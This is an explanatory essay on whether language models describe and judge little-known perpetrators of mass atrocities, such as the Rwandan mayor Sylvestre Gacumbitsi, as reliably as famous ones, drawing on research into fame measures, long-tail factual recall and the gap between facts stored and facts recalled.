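# Do language models judge obscure wrongdoers as reliably as famous ones?

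## The question and how a language model comes to describe a person

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on large language models, computer programs that produce text one small piece at a time. People ask them about history, including the perpetrators of mass atrocities. A perpetrator here is someone whom a court or settled historical research has shown to have ordered or committed such crimes. Nearly everyone has heard of a handful of these people, but only survivors, prosecutors and a few specialists would recognise the names of the great majority. It is an open question whether chatbots describe and judge obscure perpetrators as reliably as famous ones, and the answer affects how far people can trust chatbots as a source of history.

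If a user types "Tell me about Adolf Hitler," a good answer identifies him as the dictator of Germany from 1933 to 1945, describes his part in starting the Second World War, and states that he was responsible for the Holocaust, the murder of about six million Jews. It need not moralise at length, but it should make clear that the killing was a crime.

Now suppose the same user types "Tell me about Sylvestre Gacumbitsi." Gacumbitsi was the mayor of Rusumo, a commune in Rwanda, from 1983 until April 1994, when the genocide against the country's Tutsi minority began. *Sylvestre Gacumbitsi Sentenced to Thirty Years Imprisonment*, a 2004 notice from the International Criminal Tribunal for Rwanda, gives his trial judges' findings. In the week after 7 April, he met military leaders and the Interahamwe militia, made sure they received weapons, and held meetings at which he urged the population to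 kill Tutsi. On 15 April, at a church in Nyarubuye where thousands of people had gathered, he killed a Tutsi himself, gave the signal to start the massacre, and ordered local police to take part. Over the next two days he joined further attacks on the church, in which the attackers killed survivors. The judges convicted him of genocide, and of extermination and rape as crimes against humanity.

In 2006 the appeals judges raised Gacumbitsi's sentence from thirty years to life. They also convicted him of murder for the deaths of two Tutsi tenants, who were killed hours after he evicted them, according to the tribunal's notice *Appeals Chamber Increases Gacumbitsi's Sentence to Life*. Tambadou (2023) reports in *Registrar's Submission Concerning Mr. Sylvestre Gacumbitsi* that he died in Mali on 10 September 2023, while still serving that sentence.

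A sound answer could leave out much of this, but it needs the genocide conviction, the killings at Nyarubuye and the final prison sentence rather than the first one. It also needs to keep the facts in proportion. The trial judges accepted as a mitigating circumstance that Gacumbitsi had been known as a good mayor before April 1994, but an answer that opened with that reputation would mislead the reader, even though it is accurate.

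### How a model picks up facts from text

The first stage of building a language model, pretraining, consists of one exercise repeated over an enormous body of text: given the beginning of a passage, predict what comes next. The unit of prediction is the token, a word or a fragment of a word. *PretrainRL* (2026), a paper on factual errors in language models, writes the exercise as a quantity that training tries to make as small as possible:

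$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}} \sum_{i} \log P(x_i \mid x_{<i}; \theta)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the body of text, $x$ is a passage from it, $x_i$ is the token at position $i$, and $x_{<i}$ is everything before that token. The model's parameters, $\theta$, are the numbers that training adjusts, and $P$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The logarithm turns a poor prediction into a large penalty. The penalty is 0.69 if the model gave the right token a probability of one half, and 4.6 if it gave one in a hundred.

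Facts enter the model because they improve predictions. In the sentence "The appeals judges sentenced Sylvestre Gacumbitsi to life imprisonment," a model that knows grammar and legal prose can expect something like a number of years or "life" after "to", but it needs the fact itself to predict which. It can therefore lower its penalty by encoding the fact in its parameters, and each further passage that contains the fact pushes the parameters a little more in the same direction. Hitler's crimes appear in a great many passages and in many different wordings, while Gacumbitsi's appear in court papers, a few news reports and some law journal articles. *PretrainRL* identifies this imbalance in how often facts occur as a primary source of hallucination, the fluent statement of falsehoods.

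Much of what a model can state about a person depends on the person's name. *LMEnt* (2025), a set of models and annotated training text for tracing where knowledge comes from, builds on earlier evidence that names are central to how models acquire knowledge. To produce a model with as little factual knowledge as possible, *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) replaced the names of people, places and events in the training text with placeholders, which left the model nothing to attach the facts to. For an obscure person, this likely means that a model may have learned a good deal about the massacre at Nyarubuye and still produce little of it when the question contains only the mayor's name.

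Models also pick up tone from their pretraining text. People who write about Hitler condemn him repeatedly and in plain words. Text about Gacumbitsi is mostly legal prose, where the verdict and the sentence express the condemnation. Ulloa, Zucker and colleagues (2025), in *From prosthetic memory to prosthetic denial*, argue that without further "normative finetuning" a model's answers about mass atrocities largely follow the statistics of the words in its training data. If they are right, a model with only pretraining would describe Hitler more harshly than Gacumbitsi, even if it got the facts about both men right.

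### Later training and web search

After pretraining, a model does little more than continue text. Developers then train it on examples of good conversations and comparisons between better and worse answers, so that it responds helpfully and handles harmful or sensitive subjects as they intend. Safety training is the part of this work that teaches the model how to behave.

The developer Anthropic has published the document that guides this process for its Claude models. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and conduct that the company wants from them. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) explains how the company uses the document in training. Claude models use it to write conversations in which it might be relevant, to write responses in line with its values, and to rank possible responses. Anthropic can then use this material to train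 later models. Training on a ranking changes the same probabilities as before, making the model more likely to produce answers like the high-ranked ones and less likely to produce answers like the low-ranked ones.

This stage can determine, for example, whether a model goes along with genocide denial or how much condemnation it adds to a biography, but it is a poor way for the model to learn biographies. Developers may well have written training examples about Hitler or the Holocaust, but it would be surprising if any had written one about the mayor of Rusumo. Outsiders can seldom check which examples were used. Lee, Ehrenreich and colleagues (2026) object in *AI and The Future of Holocaust Research & Memory* that the ethical guardrails of language models are not public.

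A chatbot may also use retrieval, in which software fetches documents, for example through a web search, and gives the model their text along with the user's question. The model predicts its answer from both, so the answer can include facts that pretraining did not store in the model's parameters. Some researchers would like models to retrieve most facts instead of memorising them. *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025) describes a training procedure that does not penalise the model for mispredicting factual details, so the model is less likely to memorise them. The model instead fetches them from a database when needed.

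When a chatbot searches the web, its answer depends on the documents it finds. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) describes a way to check such an answer by splitting it into single statements, comparing each with the source the chatbot cites for it, and assessing whether that source is credible. An answer can pass both checks and still be wrong if the source is out of date. The International Crimes Database's *Sylvestre Gacumbitsi v. The Prosecutor* carefully sets out his acts day by day, but it still lists him as serving his life sentence in Mali, years after his death. A chatbot that read only the tribunal's 2004 notice would give his sentence as thirty years, which has been superseded. Hundreds of other pages correct an outdated page about Hitler, but a search for Gacumbitsi may find only a few pages in total.

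### Who asks, and who can check

People now commonly use AI to learn history. Fuqua and Townsend, in *How Often Does the Public Use AI for Humanities Tasks?*, report on a January 2026 survey of 1,144 American adults. More respondents had used AI to learn about the history of a subject than for any of the other eleven tasks in the survey. 46% had done so at least once, and 19% did so daily or weekly. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, found in February that about four in ten US adults use chatbots to search for information and six in ten read the AI summaries at the top of search results. Nearly half of American teenagers have used chatbots for research, according to The Star's *More than half of teens use chatbots for schoolwork, survey finds* (2026).

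Many of these readers do not read past the answer. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* found that, across six countries, only a third of people who see AI-generated search answers consistently click through to the sources, and 28% rarely or never do. In interviews in the United States and India for CNTI's *Where Information Comes From*, people tended to take the mere presence of links as an assurance of accuracy, which may be one reason. Lee and colleagues fear that users will accept distorted accounts of the Holocaust because they cannot recognise the distortion. They also note that visits from ChatGPT to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's online encyclopedia rose steeply in 2025, though nobody can tell how many other users read only the summary.

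Their worry concerns the best-documented genocide in history, which most readers learned something about in school. A user who asks about Gacumbitsi usually has no such background, and so wouldn't recognize the error if the answer misstated his prison sentence or described him as a bystander. So even if errors were equally common for famous and obscure people, those about obscure people would go uncorrected for longer.

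### What reliability requires

Reliability, for this purpose, makes three demands on an answer.

The facts must be correct, including the person's identity, the deeds and what the courts or historians concluded. An omission that changes the reader's impression of the person, as with the good mayor, also counts as an error.

A chatbot must judge similar deeds similarly. The fair comparison for Gacumbitsi is a much better-known person who did roughly what he did, not Hitler, whose crimes were on a far larger scale. If a chatbot calls the famous person a murderer and the obscure one a "controversial local figure", fame has influenced a judgement that should depend only on the deeds. The chatbot doesn't have to moralise, since a plain statement that a man organised a massacre already conveys a judgement.

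When the model lacks reliable information about a person, its answer should make that clear and offer no judgement. Inventing an atrocity is as much a failure as omitting one, and is worse for any innocent person who shares the name.

These demands can conflict. A chatbot that declined to judge anyone would never misjudge anybody, but it would be useless. The relevant measure is how much the share of sound answers drops, if at all, from famous to obscure perpetrators of comparable crimes.

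### The argument, and a rival expectation

There is a simple argument that such a drop must exist.

1. Models recall less about less-known people, where recall means stating correct facts from training without looking anything up.
2. A model's judgement of a person depends on what it recalls about that person.
3. Safety training does not fill the gap, because the model learned it on well-known cases.

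Therefore models judge obscure perpetrators less reliably than famous ones.

As it stands the argument leaves out two ways of escape. Retrieval could supply the deeds that recall does not, and abstention could turn a failure of recall into a sound answer. A little arithmetic shows how much hangs on the latter. Let $r$ be the share of answers in which the model recalls the deeds, $j$ the share of those in which it also judges them soundly, and $a$ the share of the remaining answers in which it abstains. The share of sound answers is then

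$$r \cdot j + (1 - r) \cdot a$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that $r$ is 0.99 for a famous perpetrator and 0.60 for an obscure one. Suppose also that the model judges soundly whenever it recalls the deeds and abstains half the time when it doesn't recall them. Counting abstentions as sound, it gives sound answers in 99.5% of cases for the famous perpetrator and 80% for the obscure one. This large difference does not come from any weakness in moral judgement. If the model always abstained when it couldn't recall the deeds, the difference would disappear, but users would learn nothing about the obscure perpetrator from 40% of answers.

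The claim about safety training can be read in two ways. The modest reading is that safety training cannot supply facts about a person that the model lacks, which is hard to dispute. The bolder reading is that the training itself works best on famous cases, so a model might describe an obscure massacre correctly and still treat it too mildly. In the formula, $j$ would then be lower for less famous cases. Ulloa and colleagues give some support for the bolder reading when they call the Holocaust "likely to be the most safeguarded" of the atrocities they consider, because it is the best documented and a frequent target of denial. But this is an expectation about events, and it may not hold for individuals.

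The rival expectation, contrary to the bolder reading, is that a model that has learned general principles, such as that massacring civilians is a grave wrong, should condemn any massacre once it has the facts, whoever gave the order. Askell and colleagues base their approach on a similar belief. They accept that clear rules are more predictable, but argue that good judgement and a small set of well-understood rules "generalize better" than rules imposed without explanation. They warn that a model trained always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even where this does not serve the person, may come to care more about covering itself than about meeting the person's needs. They also concede that their training methods "remain imperfect and imprecise", so their document is better evidence of one developer's aims than of how its models behave.

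Someone who holds the rival view can accept the argument about recall and still expect models to judge obscure perpetrators less reliably in practice, because models often fail to recall what those people did. The disagreement is about how models judge when they do have the facts. If a model is given the tribunal's findings on Gacumbitsi, then on the rival view it will judge him as harshly as any famous man who did the same, while on the bolder reading of the argument it will judge him somewhat less harshly. Researchers have audited chatbots' answers about whole atrocities, but no published study appears to have made this comparison between individual perpetrators.

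## What makes a wrongdoer obscure, and how fame is measured

A person is obscure to a language model when its training text contains few passages about who they were and what they did. Public interest in a person affects the model only indirectly, because writers tend to cover people whom readers want to read about. Fame in the ordinary sense includes both how much is written about someone and how many people look them up, and most measures of fame capture one better than the other.

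### Counting passages in the training text

The most direct way to measure a wrongdoer's obscurity is to count the passages that mention them in a model's training text. Outsiders can seldom do this, because most developers keep that text private. One exception is the OLMo family of models, whose complete training text is public. In *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) searched its 7.4 trillion tokens for the names of 2,000 people, places, organisations, products and works of art. Making the text searchable took sixteen large computers seven days. The counts hold only for OLMo, because another developer may have included an archive of court judgments that OLMo lacks, or left out one that OLMo has.

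A search for a name also finds some wrong passages and misses some right ones. *LMEnt* addresses this by linking each mention in English Wikipedia to the person or thing it refers to, including mentions such as "the team" or "his hometown". Even further down the list of results, at least 97% of the passages found through this index were correct, against 84% for a text search on exact names. When the text search included nicknames and ignored capital letters, its figure fell to 27%, since a word like "Buffalo" may mean a city, a football team or an animal. Court papers would cause similar trouble, because a search for Gacumbitsi's name would find little of a judgment that calls him "the Accused" for pages on end.

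The *LMEnt* models' accuracy correlated most closely with the number of passages that mentioned both the subject of a question and its answer, and less closely with page views or the number of passages about the subject alone. For a perpetrator, then, the most useful measure is the number of passages that name him together with his crimes. The pattern also held for models whose training text went beyond Wikipedia. The *LMEnt* models are small, however, so the exact relationship may differ in commercial chatbots.

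Outsiders who cannot see the training text can still measure how readily a model predicts a name. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) defines a model's familiarity with a name $e$ as

$$\mathrm{Fam}(e) = \frac{\log p_1 + \log p_2 + \dots + \log p_n}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens in the name and $p_1$ to $p_n$ are the probabilities that the model gives to each of them in turn. A score nearer zero means a more familiar name. The drawback is that the score belongs to the name and not to its bearer. An obscure war criminal called John Smith would look familiar to any model.

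### Page views, language editions and database entries

Most researchers instead use Wikipedia page views, which are free and easy to collect. Such a stand-in is usually checked with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures put people in the same order and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. Across 22 models, page views had an average correlation of 0.70 with the familiarity score above. For the people in the OLMo study, the correlation between page views and mentions in the training text was 0.82.

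That second figure overstates how well page views track mentions. Mozafari and colleagues had sampled 5,000 people and kept only the 200 with the most mentions and the 200 with the fewest. A measure that put everyone in the correct group but ordered them at random within it would score 0.75. The correlation was 0.557 among the 200 most-mentioned people and 0.003 among the 200 least-mentioned. Page views can therefore distinguish Hitler from Gacumbitsi, but they are almost no help in telling which of two Rwandan mayors appears more often in a model's training text. The near-zero correlation among the least-mentioned people may partly come from counting errors, since one mistaken match matters more for a name with few mentions.

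*Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) compared page views in 2024 with how often names occurred in 200,000 English Wikipedia articles. The correlation was only 0.351, which suggests caution in substituting one measure of fame for the other.

Page views are a flawed measure of fame, partly because interest comes in bursts. According to *Wikipedia at 25* (Seets, Lieb and Smith, 2026), the most-viewed English article of October 2025 was about Ed Gein, with 25 million views. Gein killed two women in Wisconsin in the 1950s, and a television drama about him had just come out. Cleopatra's article gained views because Google's voice assistant offered her name as an example query. Readership also varies by language and country. English articles account for 49% of all views since 2015, China has blocked the site on the mainland since 2019, and the Hindi edition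 ranks only 25th by views, although Hindi is the world's third most spoken language. A perpetrator well known in India or China could look obscure by this measure.

Another stand-in for fame is the number of Wikipedia language editions that have an article on the person. This count gives English no extra weight, but a determined editor can inflate it. In 2025 the article in the most languages, 335, was about a little-known American artist. Grnrchst (2025) checked every version in *The article in the most languages* and found that established editors had created only six of their own accord. A network of accounts had produced the rest, probably using machine translation for many of them.

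Researchers also count a subject's statements in Wikidata, a free database that stores facts as separate entries, such as a date of birth or an office held. *TailNLG* (Draetta, Oliverio and colleagues, 2026) used this count to build a test of how well models write about rare subjects. It separated the well-known "head" from the long tail, the very large number of subjects that each get little coverage, with a Pareto cut-off, based on the rule of thumb that a fifth of the subjects hold four fifths of the statements. For example, if ten people have 200, 120, 25, 15, 12, 10, 8, 5, 3 and 2 statements, the first two hold 320 of the 400, or 80%, so the cut-off is 120 and everyone below it belongs to the long tail. *TailNLG* calculated a separate cut-off for each category of subject and kept only the long-tail subjects with a Wikipedia article in just one of English, Italian and Spanish.

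The cut-off adapts to each category, but "long tail" covers both a person with 25 statements and a person with two. A statement count also doesn't show what the statements are about. An entry could list a commander's birthplace, schools, ranks and medals without mentioning a massacre.

### Indices that combine several measures

Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, combined several measures to choose the people for a study of how models from different countries assess political figures. They started from a database of 88,937 notable people and ranked the candidates by an Adjusted Historical Popularity Index:

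$$\mathrm{AHPI} = \ln(L) + \ln(v) - \ln(CV)$$

$L$ is the number of Wikipedia language editions with an article on the person, and $v$ is the number of page views outside the English edition. $CV$, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation of the views over time divided by their average. Subtracting the logarithm of $CV$ lowers the score of someone whose views came in one burst.

In an invented example, a world-famous dictator with 150 editions, 5,000,000 views and a $CV$ of 1 scores 5.0 + 15.4 − 0, or about 20.4. A militia leader with 12 editions, 20,000 views and a $CV$ of 1.5 scores 2.5 + 9.9 − 0.4, or about 12.0. Buyl and colleagues set the cut-off for politicians and soldiers at 13, so they would have left him out. He would have needed about 55,000 views to be included.

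The cut-off was higher for some occupations and absent for others. Activists, political scientists and diplomats had none, while a group that included "extremists" had to reach 15. If the database listed the militia leader as an extremist and not as a soldier, he would need more than seven times as many views to qualify. Everyone in the sample also needed a Wikipedia summary in all six official languages of the United Nations. These rules suited a study of globally prominent people, and Buyl and colleagues acknowledge that Africa is under-represented in it. But because the rules select for prominence, they tend to exclude obscure perpetrators, so the results cannot show how models treat them.

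The index is also only as reliable as its inputs. Counting only the six genuine articles for the artist with 335 would lower his score by about 4.0 points, the difference between 12 and 16.

Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *KGHaluBench*, a test of how often models make up facts, went further and combined seven statistics:

- page views
- links from other entries
- neighbouring entries in Wikidata
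- identifiers in other databases
- the length of the Wikipedia article
- the number of Wikidata statements
- the number of references supporting them

They set the weights by putting questions to 34 models and using machine learning to find which statistics best predicted the scores. Their estimate of a question's difficulty combined the popularity index with how hard the requested facts usually were. On answers not used to set the weights, this estimate had a correlation of −0.40 with the models' scores, meaning that questions rated harder tended to get worse answers, but with many exceptions.

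An index tuned this way helps make tests equally difficult. It is less suitable for testing whether models know less about obscure people, because the weights already reflect what models tend to know. Robertson and colleagues also skipped any subject missing one of the seven statistics, which probably removed many of the most obscure. They acknowledge that Wikidata covers non-English subjects and marginalised topics thinly.

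### The same few names

Models' own answers also concentrate on a few famous people. Goethals and Rhue (2024, *One world, one opinion?*) asked three models from that year to name the "greatest", "most famous" or "most influential" person in fifteen roles, including military leader and political figure. They used five such adjectives and ten languages, and asked each question five times, for 11,250 answers. In every role, one person appeared in more than two thirds of the answers. Alan Turing appeared in 96% of the answers about computer scientists. Answers about political figures varied more. Gandhi was the most frequent in six of the ten languages, Mao Zedong in Russian and Chinese, and Nelson Mandela in Urdu and Bengali.

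Goethals and Rhue call this concentration on a few names the superstar effect. They measured it with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every name comes up equally often and approaches 1 if one name gets nearly all the mentions. The coefficient was above 0.70 for every role. They asked only about celebrated people, so it is only a guess that asking for the worst war criminals would produce an equally short list. If it does, users would rarely come across an obscure perpetrator unless they already knew the name.

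### What tends to accompany obscurity

Little-known perpetrators often differ from famous ones in other ways. Many held low rank, had fewer victims or never stood trial. Some acted very recently or in places little written about in English. If a chatbot described an unconvicted militia leader more mildly than Hitler, any of these differences might explain it.

Rank is an unreliable guide to fame. Amon Göth, the commandant of the Płaszów concentration camp, held an SS rank equivalent to captain, and millions of people know of him from the film *Schindler's List*. Ildéphonse Nizeyimana was also a captain, but few people outside Rwanda have heard of him. The Rwanda tribunal convicted him for his part in the genocide, including ordering the killing of Rosalie Gicanda, the country's former queen. Jean Kambanda, who was Rwanda's prime minister during the genocide and pleaded guilty to it, is hardly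 better known abroad. The number of victims is no better a guide, since Gein had few victims but has 25 million page views. The number of victims should still affect a model's judgement, so a milder answer about someone who killed fewer people is not necessarily an error.

The lack of a conviction matters only when the facts are in doubt. No court tried Hitler for the Holocaust, but historians have established that he was responsible. When neither a court nor historians have established responsibility, "accused of" is the correct wording, and an auditor should not count it as weak judgement.

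A commander whose crimes became widely known only last month may be missing from a model's training text, which ends at some earlier date. Web search would probably help more with him than with Gacumbitsi, because there would be many pages to find.

Language is the hardest factor to separate from obscurity, since people are often scarce in the training text because little is written about them in English. One check is to ask the model about the same person in English and in the local language. A better answer in the local language would suggest that the model has the facts but does not produce them in English.

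Théoneste Bagosora is a hard case that shows why the distinction matters. He was a Rwandan colonel and one of the main figures behind the genocide. The tribunal sentenced him to life in prison, which the appeals judges reduced to 35 years in 2011. He was senior, a court convicted him, the victims numbered in the hundreds of thousands, and the events are more than thirty years old. If a model judges him less reliably than a famous wrongdoer, these facts rule out most explanations except that he is well known in Rwanda and little known elsewhere. Rwandans' knowledge of him reaches a model only if someone has written it down in text that developers collect. Training data probably contains less about him than about Hitler and more than about Gacumbitsi, which makes him a fairly clean test of fame.

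Stepan Bandera, by contrast, has been written about extensively in many languages. He led a faction of the Organisation of Ukrainian Nationalists, and many Ukrainians honour him as a fighter for independence. Members of his movement massacred tens of thousands of Poles during the Second World War, largely while he was in German custody, and historians disagree about how much responsibility he bears. If a chatbot hedges about Bandera, obscurity cannot be the reason. The hedging may even be right, since no court has found, and historians have not agreed, that he ordered the killings.

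### Thin records and slanted ones

Measures of fame show how much text exists about a person but not who wrote it. With Hitler this hardly matters, because so many independent writers have covered him. The few pages about a militia leader may come mostly from his own movement, or from the government that fought him.

Even a heavily studied subject can suffer from this. Grabowski and Klein (2023) examined 25 English Wikipedia articles, and nearly 300 of the pages where editors discuss and dispute them, in *Wikipedia's Intentional Distortion of the History of the Holocaust*. They concluded that a group of committed editors had spent a decade promoting a Polish nationalist version of events. The articles played down Polish antisemitism and exaggerated how much Poles did to save Jews and how much Jews collaborated with the Nazis. Other editors tried to correct the articles and often failed. In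 The Panther's article *Two university professors uncover decade of corruption in Wikipedia's historical accounts*, Klein said she feared ChatGPT would spread such misinformation further.

Grabowski and Klein studied articles about the Holocaust in Poland, not biographies of obscure perpetrators. A slanted article about a little-known person would probably last at least as long, because fewer editors would notice it. Copying makes the problem worse. Grnrchst reports that every translation of the artist's article left out an unflattering phrase from the headline of a newspaper story it cited. Anyone counting passages or language editions would count these copies as hundreds of separate sources, and a model trained on them would be exposed to the same omission each time.

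A slanted record is harder for a model to handle than an empty one. A model with no training data about a militia leader may at least respond that it has no information about him. If its only data about him comes from his supporters, it may reproduce their account accurately and describe him as a liberator.

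## How factual recall changes as a person gets less known

The argument assumes that models recall less about less-known people. Evidence for this goes back to 2022. Kandpal and colleagues found that models answered questions more accurately when more training documents covered the subject, and Mallen and colleagues found a similar pattern with Wikipedia page views. Larger models improved mainly on popular subjects. Both teams saw retrieval as the remedy. The models they tested were far weaker than today's, so their results don't show whether the difference persists.

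### What models state about popular and obscure subjects

Most factual tests put set questions to a model. Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, instead told models to list everything they knew about a subject as short statements, each giving one fact. They compared each list with a Wikipedia article and up to twenty web documents. Precision is the share of a model's statements that these documents support. Coverage is the share of the facts in the documents that the model's list includes. (Giordano and Razniewski call this recall, in a different sense from the one used so far.)

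In one experiment in June 2026, they drew 200 subjects from each of three popularity groups, defined by the number of statements in a subject's Wikidata entry. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4, DeepSeek's V3.2, and Meta's Llama 4 Scout.

| Model | Measure | Under 20 statements | 20 to 49 | 50 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Coverage | 34.0% | 34.0% | 47.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | Precision | 69.0% | 64.2% | 62.2% |
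| DeepSeek V3.2 | Coverage | 35.4% | 36.8% | 47.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Precision | 37.4% | 42.8% | 48.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Coverage | 9.2% | 9.2% | 8.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Precision | 46.4% | 43.0% | 43.4% |

Only DeepSeek V3.2 did worse on obscure subjects in both coverage and precision. GPT-5.4's coverage was thirteen percentage points lower for obscure subjects than for famous ones, but its precision was seven points higher, meaning that a larger share of what it stated was right. Llama 4 Scout covered so little about anyone that popularity made no difference. Each figure rests on 500 sampled statements or facts, so a difference of less than about six points could be chance. GPT-5.4's difference in coverage is well above that, but its difference in precision is only just above it.

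The instructions told models to expect 50 to 100 facts or more for very popular subjects and perhaps five or ten for less popular ones, which would lower coverage of obscure subjects regardless of what a model had stored. But the results may understate how much recall falls for more obscure people, because even the least popular subjects had at least ten Wikidata statements and a Wikipedia article of 2,000 characters or more. Many militia leaders have neither. A true statement also lowers a model's precision if the documents don't mention it.

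### People are harder than events

The experiment mixed people with places, organisations and other subjects. In a separate test, Giordano and Razniewski took 100 subjects from each of ten categories, and all three models scored lowest on people. GPT-5.4 covered 13.5% of the facts about people and 39.6% of those about events. DeepSeek V3.2 covered 12.6% and 37.1%.

GPT-5.4 returned an empty list for 32 of the 100 people, and for no more than 16 subjects in any other category. Giordano and Razniewski suspect deliberate abstention, possibly a side effect of safety training. Abstention can explain only part of the gap between people and events, because leaving out the 32 empty lists would raise GPT-5.4's coverage of people to about 20%, half its figure for events. The people may also have been more obscure than the events, since the categories were not matched for popularity. Even so, the result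 suggests that a model might give a fair account of the massacre at Nyarubuye and a poor one of the mayor who led it.

Models also struggled with questions about people in other recent tests. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, asked models for a computer scientist's field and one checkable detail, such as a paper or a co-author. Even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not reliably answer for researchers whose work had been cited only 10 to 50 times. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) tested 30 models on French quiz questions. Eighteen scored below 50% on people, music, films and news, while average scores were highest on history and geography. Questions about obscure perpetrators involve both people and history, so these results do not show whether scores on them would be closer to those for people or those for history.

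*Structural Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test on 1,527 philosophers born between 1800 and 1850, most of them presumably little known. A model had to supply their birth and death dates, birthplaces, citizenship, influences and fields of work. The model scored poorly, and many of its answers did not match Wikidata, although some of these may have been true facts that Wikidata lacked.

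### Why a rarely seen fact is hard to recall

Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) explain in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a survey of research on rare facts, that a fact's expected effect on the model's parameters is proportional to how often it occurs in training. A rare fact causes only a few small changes, which later training on more common material can partly undo. The model can also lower its training loss without learning the fact, by predicting what is typical. In their example, a model learns to expect that someone born in eighteenth-century France was a peasant.

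Storage causes a further difficulty. A model has to represent far more facts than it has independent dimensions to put them in, so the representations overlap and interfere with each other. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, treat recall as a problem of picking out a signal from this noise. In their simplified account, a model recalls fact $i$ when

$$s_i(f_i) > \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}$$

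where $f_i$ is how often the fact occurs in training, $s_i$ is the strength of the signal it leaves, and $N$ is the number of dimensions available for storing facts. With 10,000 dimensions the noise is about 0.01, and with 40,000 it is about 0.005. A model therefore needs four times the room to recall a fact whose signal is half as strong.

To test the idea, Smith and colleagues asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, ranging from subjects with millions of publications to some with fewer than 50. They then checked whether the references existed and had the right details. For the 16 models used in their main analysis, the quality of the references followed

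$$\text{quality} = \sigma(\alpha \log_{10} P + \beta \log_{10} S + \gamma)$$

Here $P$ is the number of parameters, $S$ is the number of publications on the topic, and $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are constants fitted to the data. The S-shaped function $\sigma$ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Model size and topic frequency together explained 60% of the variation in quality. In a linear approximation, ten times as many publications raised quality by about 0.08, and ten times as many parameters raised it by about 0.22 among Meta's Llama models. By those figures, a model would need to be roughly 2.3 times as large to make up for a tenfold drop in publications on a topic.

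Smith and colleagues studied references rather than biographies, and they acknowledge that their data fit the signal-and-noise account without proving it. If the same curve holds for people, recall should fall fastest in the middle of the range of fame. A little more or less text would hardly affect recall of world-famous dictators, and recall of people whom almost nobody has written about would already be too low to fall much further. A moderately documented figure like Bagosora might be on the steep part of the curve, where recall varies most from one model to another.

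Li tested models on up to 1,400 factual questions in seven grades of obscurity. Across 93 models with published parameter counts, accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of size. Release date made no measurable difference once size was taken into account. A small recent model can match a much larger old one on reasoning tests, where it can work out the answer, but it cannot deduce a fact such as when an obscure institution opened.

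Later stages can also keep a model from stating facts it learned in pretraining. Badhe and colleagues note that training on human feedback can teach a model to hedge or abstain on obscure questions, because the training penalizes a wrong answer more than an evasive one. Chatbots also choose each token partly at random, and many first discard the least likely candidates. If the correct name of a commune has a probability of 2% and is among the discarded tokens, the chatbot can never produce it.

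### Facts that are stored but do not come out

When a model fails to give Gacumbitsi's sentence, it may never have stored that fact, or it may have stored it but be unable to produce it when asked that question. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, separated these cases using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and 13 models. To check storage, they gave a model the original passage up to the point where the fact appeared and had it supply the rest. They counted the fact as stored if the model was right in most attempts. To check recall, they removed the passage and asked four questions about the fact, and the model had to answer all four correctly most of the time.

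The strongest models had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without step-by-step reasoning they failed to recall a quarter to a third of them. Popularity affected recall much more than storage. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth. It recalled 84.6% of the stored facts from the most-viewed pages and 63.3% of those from the least-viewed.

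Multiplying these rates gives the share of facts that the model stored and recalled, about 84% for popular pages and 60% for unpopular ones. If it had stored the unpopular facts as completely as the popular ones, the gap would have shrunk only from 24 points to 21. The older explanation, that models have no room for rare facts, is therefore incomplete for the strongest models on subjects with Wikipedia pages. It still fits small models. The smallest version of Google's Gemma 3 failed to store 85% of the facts, compared with 23% for the largest.

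Calderon and colleagues caution that Wikipedia contains relatively prominent facts. The details of Gacumbitsi's conduct at Nyarubuye, by contrast, come from a long judgment that may appear in the training text only once or twice, so a model may well not have stored them. In *LMEnt*, small models answered 66% of questions correctly when the subject and answer often appeared together in training, but only 7.4% of all test questions. The models also learned facts better from passages that named the people or things involved, so pages about "the Accused" are poor training material.

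Recall also depends on the order in which a text presents a fact. OpenAI's GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had stored when the question followed the order of the original text, and 74% when the question reversed it. There was no such drop when the model picked the answer from a list. This probably puts obscure perpetrators at a disadvantage. An article about a massacre usually mentions the place and the killings before the local official responsible, so a user who starts with the official's name is asking in reverse. For example, a model may answer "Who led the killings at Nyarubuye?" better than "Who was Sylvestre Gacumbitsi?"

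### What step-by-step reasoning recovers

Many current models can write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. When Gemini 3 Pro did this, its recall of stored facts rose by 20.1 points for unpopular pages and 11.3 points for popular ones, narrowing the gap from about 21 points to 12.5. Models built for such reasoning used it to recover 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but did not recall directly, and at most a fifth of the facts that the test had not found to be stored.

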